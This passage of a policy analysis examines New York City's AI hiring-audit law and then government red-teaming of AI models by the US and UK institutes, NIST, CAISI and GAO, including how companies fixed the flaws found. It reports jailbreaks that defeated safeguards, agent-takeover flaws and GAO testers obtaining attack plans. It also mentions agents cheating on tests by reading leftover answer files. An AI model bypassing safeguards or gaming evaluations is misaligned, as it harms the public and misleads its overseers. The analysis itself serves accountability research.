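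For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this comparison can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews the top 20, of whom 16 are from group A and 4 from group B. The ratio at that cutoff is 0.25.

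The rules allow an audit to use test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied did so. In some of these, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so the results didn't show how the hiring tool treats anyone. The rules also let employers pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

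NIST's voluntary face recognition tests are better in this respect because NIST runs competing algorithms on the same photographs and publishes the scores in one place. In New York the data vary from audit to audit, and the results are scattered across company websites. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

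### The search for posted audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

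The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The researchers had also added employers already known to have posted audits to the sampling pool, which may have raised the count.

A missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken the law. The employer might not have used hiring software, or might have given it too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have broken the law, for example by paying for an audit and keeping it private. Someone checking the employer's website couldn't tell which explanation was true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

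The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law did affect its behavior. This spared applicants for those jobs from the software, but it also meant the company didn't need to find out whether the software was biased.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This suggests that employers were publishing mainly favorable results, though Wright and colleagues couldn't prove it.

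However, employers did publish some bad numbers. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

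The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and very few by June 2025, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test it, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. In one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

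A better hotline would probably have helped only a little. The department asks people to include the tool's name and type in their complaint, but applicants whose employer never notified them are unlikely to know either, or even to know that software was involved.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The 32 companies didn't include employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

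The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

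The city's first point is literally true but weak, because a department that waits for complaints and gets very few wouldn't see widespread non-compliance even if it existed. The point about resources is stronger. Checking an employer that has posted nothing means finding out what software it uses and how much weight its managers give the output, which takes far longer than reading a web page.

The extent of the city's enforcement powers is also disputed. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand records. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, say the law does allow proactive enforcement.

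### Why an employer might risk the fine

The repair model compares cost with expected loss, and the same comparison applies to posting an audit. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so the total could be higher. But the expected loss also depends on how likely the city is to notice.

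Rejected applicants can also use an employer's poor audit result in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise some clients that breaking the audit law is safer than complying with it. In the table, an audit costs $20,000, and posting a poor result adds a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, or $100,000 on average. All the figures except the fine are invented.

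| Result the employer expects | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Cost of complying | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | $5,475 | $20,000 | No |
| Good | 10% | $54,750 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Poor | 10% | $54,750 | $120,000 | No |
| Poor | 50% | $273,750 | $120,000 | Yes |

With a 1% chance of a fine, neither employer has a financial reason to comply. At 10%, only the employer that expects a good result has one. Modest enforcement could therefore increase the number of published audits while making hiring software look fairer than it is.

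The fine gives employers no direct reason to repair a biased tool, since they can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply fully. Pressure to repair it has to come from lawsuits, bad publicity or other regulators. The federal employment commission's 2025 decision to close complaints based only on disparate impact reduced that pressure, though workers can still sue.

Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Courts there may consider an employer's testing for bias when judging a discrimination claim. That could reward employers for testing, but the law doesn't require them to test or to show applicants the results.

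### Weak enforcement and the changes in 2026

New York's experience is good evidence that a legal duty to test can achieve little when the enforcing agency rarely checks compliance. The law did lead to the publication of more than a hundred audits, some with unflattering results. But Gerchick and colleagues, publishing in June 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

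The case can't show whether the audits reduced discrimination or how employers would respond to regular inspections and fines, which the city hadn't tried during the period these studies cover. Even with better enforcement, the loose definition would let an employer avoid an audit by giving the software slightly less weight. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, so that officials could at least see who had filed without searching hundreds of websites.

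The city may soon provide better evidence. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under the Biden administration, became the department's commissioner in 2026. His plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

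If the city fines employers for missing audits and many more audits appear, that would suggest weak enforcement was the main problem. If most employers instead show that their software falls outside the law, the law's definition of covered software is probably a bigger obstacle.

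## Government red-teaming and what companies fixed

Although New York City can fine employers over their hiring software, it has rarely looked for violations. Government red-teamers search hard for flaws in AI models but can't order companies to fix them. Four tests between 2024 and 2026 give some evidence of how companies respond to the findings without such an order.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

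In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both companies had signed research agreements with the American institute that year, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

The institutes ran separate tests of each model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, but not o1's. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their access only as a "limited period" before release. Staff began with practice tasks, fixed faults in their setup that were reducing the model's performance, and then ran the full tests.

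The testers judged whether a new model added to the danger by comparing it with models that people could already use. The table shows the share of hacking challenges each model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Hacking test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Technical non-expert" tasks (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
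| "Cybersecurity apprentice" tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

The table gives two apprentice-level scores for o1 because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give both in their report on that model. Claude, a comparison model in that report, scored higher than it had in the first report. It solved 35% of the American challenges, up from 32.5%, a difference of one challenge. Its apprentice-level score rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13.

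Small tests produce noisy scores. The institutes measured the noise with the standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar challenges. For a model that solves a share p of N challenges, the o1 report's method gives

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ (N − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

On the American challenges, o1 scored 45%, give or take 8 points, and the best comparison model scored 35%, give or take almost as much. On those figures alone, o1's lead could be luck. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, so the improvement was probably real but narrow.

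Claude completed 66% of the British software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best comparison model, and 47% of the general reasoning tasks, against 35%. In the American test of improving other AI models, Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model averaged 48%, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result.

The biology results depended on whether the model could use tools. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, Claude without tools did clearly worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables. With ordinary scientific software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute withheld its own biology findings on both models.

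Claude's safeguards did badly against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. US AISI scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it would help a wrongdoer. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

UK AISI had developed and tuned one of its attacks on the version of Claude released in June 2024, and the attack got harmful answers from that version to 99% of one set of questions on the first try. Against the new version, it got harmful answers to 78% on the first try and 98% within five tries. The drop in the first-try rate may not reflect better safeguards, since the attack was tuned to the older version. The institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers.

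Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, so it could have delayed the release. The institutes had no power to require a delay, and they didn't advise Anthropic either way. In both reports, they warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". They published the Claude findings on November 19, four weeks after the release. The public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, doesn't mention any fixes.

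The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results raised "alarming questions". It was right about the safeguards, but the case for delaying the release was weak. The institutes noted that other public models had similar weaknesses, and Claude's abilities were close to those of models already on sale. Keeping it off the market would have cost Anthropic money and left attackers with several alternatives.

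That reasoning depended on the limited abilities of 2024's models. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks has since risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Newer models have improved further, so a working jailbreak now gives an attacker much more capable help.

### The red-teaming report that NIST never published

NIST also ran a test in the autumn of 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled in the online stage, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful food advice and a travel assistant invent facts.

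In its pilot, NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and recipes that ignored a user's dietary needs represented problems such as harmful bias (NIST, 2025).

The 30 highest scorers advanced to a second stage, held during a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24–26. One of them, who has a doctorate in the humanities, said in *Red Teaming 2* that developers now had to worry about people with that background breaking their models. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform called Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The companies had applied to take part, and some of their staff attended.

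Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many each product had, so it can't be used to compare the four companies.

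The participants also had to evaluate NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI by using it to classify what they found. They reported that some of its categories were too vague to be useful. This feedback took little effort to get and was valuable to NIST because companies were already using the guide voluntarily.

The participants wrote a report that "was never published", one of them complained in *unofficial publication* (2025). The post notes that the date was January 2025, when Trump took office, but doesn't explicitly connect the two. Sources told *Wired* that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to diversity programs. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction.

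All of these explanations come from anonymous sources, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues still referred to the government body behind the second stage only as an "undisclosed" partner.

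NIST did publish a report on the first stage in November 2025, under Trump. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organizations. The detailed example scores identify the products only as Applications A, B and C, and NIST warns against comparing them. The administration evidently didn't object to every red-teaming report, though one about television spoilers in unnamed products is much easier to publish than one about terrorist recruitment and a well-known model.

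The companies could have learned about the flaws from their own staff at the event and then fixed them quietly, but neither the participants nor the organizers mention a repair in their accounts. Telling Meta about Llama's flaws wasn't enough, because other organizations run their own copies of the model, which Meta can't repair. Those organizations also needed the findings, or at least a warning.

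Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises help smaller companies that can't afford their own expert red-teamers. Only the participating companies benefit if everyone else has to rediscover the same flaws.

### The repairs of 2025

The best evidence that voluntary testing leads to fixes comes from 2025. On September 12, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the UK institute and the American institute, by then called CAISI.

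CAISI's biggest success was with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked, and red-teamed it after its release in July. It found two previously unreported flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

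CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. From May to August, its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes and its internal policies. It also turned off the system that would normally ban their accounts. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

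Anthropic had both institutes test the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says it gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, and let them see the filters' scores during testing. The table lists what the two companies said they had done about the main findings. A universal jailbreak is one that works on many different harmful requests.

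| Finding | Found by | Company's response | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | OpenAI fixed both | One business day |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK institute | Some led to product fixes, some to better enforcement and some to retrained filters | Not stated |
| Inputs that bypassed Anthropic's early filters | CAISI and UK institute | Anthropic patched them | Not stated |
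| A universal jailbreak that Anthropic's detection missed | CAISI and UK institute | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Not stated |
| A later universal jailbreak | CAISI and UK institute | Anthropic was using it to improve its safeguards | Unfinished in September 2025 |

The ChatGPT Agent case comes closer than any earlier case to the standard of a dated finding, a matching repair and some sign that the company hadn't already planned the repair. The testers found the flaws in or after July, and OpenAI fixed them by September. OpenAI called the flaws "novel" and credited CAISI with finding them, so it probably hadn't already planned to fix them.

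OpenAI probably acted so fast because a flaw that lets strangers take over customers' accounts could do a company serious harm, and this one took at most a day to fix. Any sensible company would have fixed it, whether a government, a customer or a hobbyist had reported it. CAISI found the flaws and proved that they were dangerous, which required skill and persistence but no legal power.

Anthropic's redesign is better evidence that voluntary testing can lead to expensive repairs. Anthropic was under no obligation and could have blocked only the jailbreak that the testers had found, but it rebuilt the system to deal with the whole class of attacks. It didn't disclose what this cost, or whether its engineers had wanted to rebuild the system anyway.

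The evidence for these repairs comes mainly from the companies that made them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's statement does the same. The agencies presumably would have objected to a false account of their work, so the repairs very likely happened, but their endorsement is much weaker evidence that the posts are complete.

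OpenAI also reported the UK institute's view that the safeguards had become "substantially" stronger. By the end, determined experts could still find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four AI products without telling their makers. GAO usually audits the government's own work for Congress and, like CAISI, cannot order a company to fix a product.

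Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. In April 2026, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each, randomly assigning each product to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four products gave investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that every product's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them all with common methods. They then checked the attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

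GAO was concerned about speed, because the products assembled existing, scattered information into a workable plan within hours, when it might otherwise have taken weeks or months. That time saving seems plausible, but having experts confirm that a plan would work doesn't measure how much the AI helped. To measure that, investigators would need to compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who have only a search engine.

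One company told GAO that it had received more than 300 prompts from the investigators, and that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Walsh's reply is right for this kind of danger, because an attacker can keep trying and one success after hundreds of failures is enough.

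Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and the company can suspend the account. A high refusal rate is therefore reassuring only if the company also notices users who keep trying and permanently stops them.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. They pointed to their policies and layers of protection, and generally argued that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. The objection was reasonable, because GAO ran each test only once and gave the products different scenarios, so the results can't show which product is safest. GAO also didn't reveal which product gave which plan.

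GAO gave its findings to the companies that asked for them. It left the prompts out of the public report to avoid publishing instructions for an attack. The secrecy is justified, but it means nobody outside GAO and the companies can repeat the test to see whether the improvements work. GAO could run the same scenarios again in a year and publish how many succeeded.

For now, GAO's recommendations are only advice, and any pressure on the companies has to come from Congress. Hassan said a major attack would eventually happen if Congress did nothing. FedScoop reported that she was expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, where she could hold hearings on the findings. Real-world cases may help her argument. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings.

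### Fast repairs and selective accounts

The 2025 repairs are a strong argument for cooperation. The UK institute's testers could work on individual parts of OpenAI's safeguards with other parts switched off. Anthropic said that deeper access led to more sophisticated findings. GAO's investigators had only the public products, so they could prove that the safeguards failed but probably couldn't see why, which a company needs to know to make a lasting repair.

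A regulator could demand the same access by law, but would find it harder to demand weekly meetings with engineers who want to help. The 2025 work depended on the companies building custom versions of their systems for the testers, and employees who expected the testing to lead to a fine would have reason to do only the minimum.

One objection to voluntary testing is that the company chooses which model to submit, which flaws to fix and which repairs to announce. OpenAI reported in a post that "some" of the UK institute's findings had led to each kind of repair, but it didn't say how many had led to none. If the institute had filed 14 reports, for example, the post would be accurate whether OpenAI had acted on all of them or only six.

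An agreement that produced good results in 2025 didn't guarantee the UK institute access to a later, more powerful model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. At the time, only selected American organizations could use the model. The institute can still look for problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. By Transformer's account of the mid-2026 models, the UK institute was also the one that had published findings.

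Companies also choose what testers examine, and this affects which areas get fixed. OpenAI's work with the UK institute concerned biological misuse. GAO tested safeguards against planning explosives and grid attacks, and bypassed them with common methods. Both results can hold because a company can have strong safeguards in one area and weak ones in another. Praise for the strong safeguards could easily give the public too much confidence in the weak ones.

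CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that when the companies published their accounts in 2025, experts were questioning whether the American and British governments had put competition ahead of safety. It also quoted Md Raz, a doctoral student in cybersecurity at New York University, who found that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with each release. His experience fits the companies' accounts, though GAO's later success shows that jailbreaking was not necessarily hard.

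The evidence suggests that companies quickly fix the flaws government testers find when those flaws endanger customers and are easy to fix, and that they sometimes make larger repairs. How often they leave known flaws unfixed is unknown, because they don't have to publish that information and the agencies haven't published it either.

The agencies could report what companies fixed without helping attackers. Every six months, CAISI could publish the number of serious flaws it had reported to each company, how many the company had fixed within 90 days and how many it had declined to fix. A company might respond by leaving the program, which is the usual risk with voluntary testing. But a company with a good record would have reason to want the figures published.

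### When the test itself misleads

Even a complete list of findings and repairs would leave out the flaws that testers missed. In 2024 the institutes spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to hire a person for the same tasks, and they warned that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. The UK institute said it didn't have time to find the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Users have months to discover tricks that testers with limited access never try.

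The institutes also tested an early version of o1 that differed from the one the public got. It had trouble using software tools, which may have lowered its scores, and it lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the released version. The UK institute acknowledged that it might have counted a few of its own technical failures as failures by Claude.

Other problems can make a model look more capable than it is. The American institute's hacking and biology questions were public, so the answers might have been in a model's training data. The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, partly to avoid this. The American institute also pointed out that a multiple-choice biology exam is only a preliminary guide to whether a model would help someone in a real laboratory.

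AI agents also sometimes cheat on tests, which is a newer and less familiar problem. If an agent solves 16 of 40 hacking challenges properly and gets four more by reading an answer file the testers forgot to delete, it scores 50%, but its real success rate is 40%. Testers who read only the scores would overestimate its hacking ability and miss its tendency to break the rules, which may be the more important finding.

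Testers can catch some cheating by reading how an agent worked through a task. In 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read o1's attempts at the hacking challenges to judge its strengths and weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor its products, which helped the testers find vulnerabilities faster.

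Testers can rely on a model's written reasoning only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If it doesn't, they may need to examine the model's internal workings, which requires the developer's permission when the weights are secret.

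## Testing by agreement at NIST's AI center

CAISI needs a developer's permission to test a closed model beyond the public product, which it gets by signing agreements. By May 2026, five American companies had signed, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Yet its most detailed public reports are about Chinese models, which it could download without permission.

### What the five companies agreed to

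OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 a spokesperson called the two partnerships "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On May 5 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

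The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An early test gives the company time to fix a flaw before customers encounter it. A test after release covers the version people use, which may differ from the one tested earlier, as it did with o1 in 2024.

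Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Otherwise, refusals can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 24 of the other 30. Its score is 24%, but it might solve 80 of the 100 for someone who got past the refusals.

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests and adding separate filters to catch others. For a July 2026 report, CAISI measured the abilities of three American models with the filters off but the training intact. This let CAISI ask questions that customers can't, but it reached the models through the companies' cloud services rather than running them on its own machines. It may get deeper access in other evaluations.

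The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters when the test questions are secret, as some about nuclear weapons would be. Officials from other agencies may take part, and many of them give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. This gives a small center access to specialists it couldn't afford to employ. But some of these officials may come from departments that buy AI or regulate its makers, which complicates the argument that companies can be candid because CAISI has no power to punish them.

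Companies can decline to sign an agreement, but NIST has not published the contracts. In its announcement, it did not specify whether a company that signs can withdraw partway through, delay a test, keep some subjects off limits or block publication. It also did not specify how long before a release the testers get a model, or what either side must do if the testers find something alarming.

The Commerce Department removed its web page about the May agreements, and the link later led to CAISI's general site, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy over how little the agencies had disclosed about their testing.

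### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

In May 2026, CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. At least five reports on particular models were public by then: the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and three on Chinese models. That is roughly one report for every eight evaluations. NIST's wording suggests that the 40 include only tests under the agreements, which would exclude the Chinese models and bring the ratio closer to one in twenty.

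Both ratios are approximate, because NIST hasn't explained what counts as one evaluation. Testing a single model for hacking, biology and chemistry could count as one evaluation or three.

The table lists five reports on Chinese models. All the models are open-weight, though CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to come out.

| Model | Date | Main finding | Results on censorship? |
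|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | No |
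| Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | Well below the leading models at hacking | No |

American models appear in these reports as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a hacking test called ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and has to build an attack that uses it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about what American models can do, but the report doesn't describe flaws that CAISI found in those models before release.

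The coverage of safeguards is fuller for the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent.

### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4

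CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It downloaded the model, ran it on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. Then it gave the model nine tests in five areas. The table shows the percentage scores.

| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
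| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. Simply averaging the percentages would treat an easy question like a hard one. The method instead gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. The chance that a model solves a task is

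p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a lead of 460.

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

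CAISI converted points into months by finding the American model with similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with models only about two months old.

### Is the gap really eight months?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On six of the nine, DeepSeek V4 scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. If only these nine tests count toward DeepSeek V4's ability score, those three carry half the weight, and one of the three results is an estimate.

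CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Two of the three tests are non-public, so developers had less chance to train on the answers. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public, but DeepSeek V4 did badly on it too. Perhaps these three are harder, and the other tests no longer separate good models from very good ones.

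CAISI presented its results less carefully than it designed the evaluation. To contrast its findings with DeepSeek's, it made a chart showing the tests DeepSeek had chosen beside the tests from CAISI's set on which DeepSeek lagged. This selects tests by their results, which the prior commitment was meant to avoid.

Three other choices in CAISI's method affect how far its comparisons apply:

- In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American models' filters before measuring their abilities. This is the right way to find out what a company can build, but customers get a version that refuses more.
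- CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own servers and didn't test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek sell. It warns that results there may differ, especially for safeguards.
- Small differences in setup can move a score. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 report six days later.

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarized CAISI's result as open models falling further behind the American frontier over time. CAISI's next assessment complicates that conclusion. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, though CAISI had changed some of the tests between assessments. I think eight months is a fair estimate of the lag on long, unfamiliar tasks but too high for exam questions.

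CAISI's reports also need scrutiny for a political reason. When the center published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Because Lutnick oversees CAISI and wants that answer, the center has to do more to show that its findings are credible. But CAISI has also published results that don't fit his claim, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive comparable American model, on five of seven tests.

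### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, the new order on classified testing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, gave a similar account. Both articles relied on the *Journal*'s report, so they don't independently confirm it.

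Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to the story by writing to two White House officials to ask that CAISI resume publishing. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released the letter on June 30, three weeks after the *Journal*'s report.

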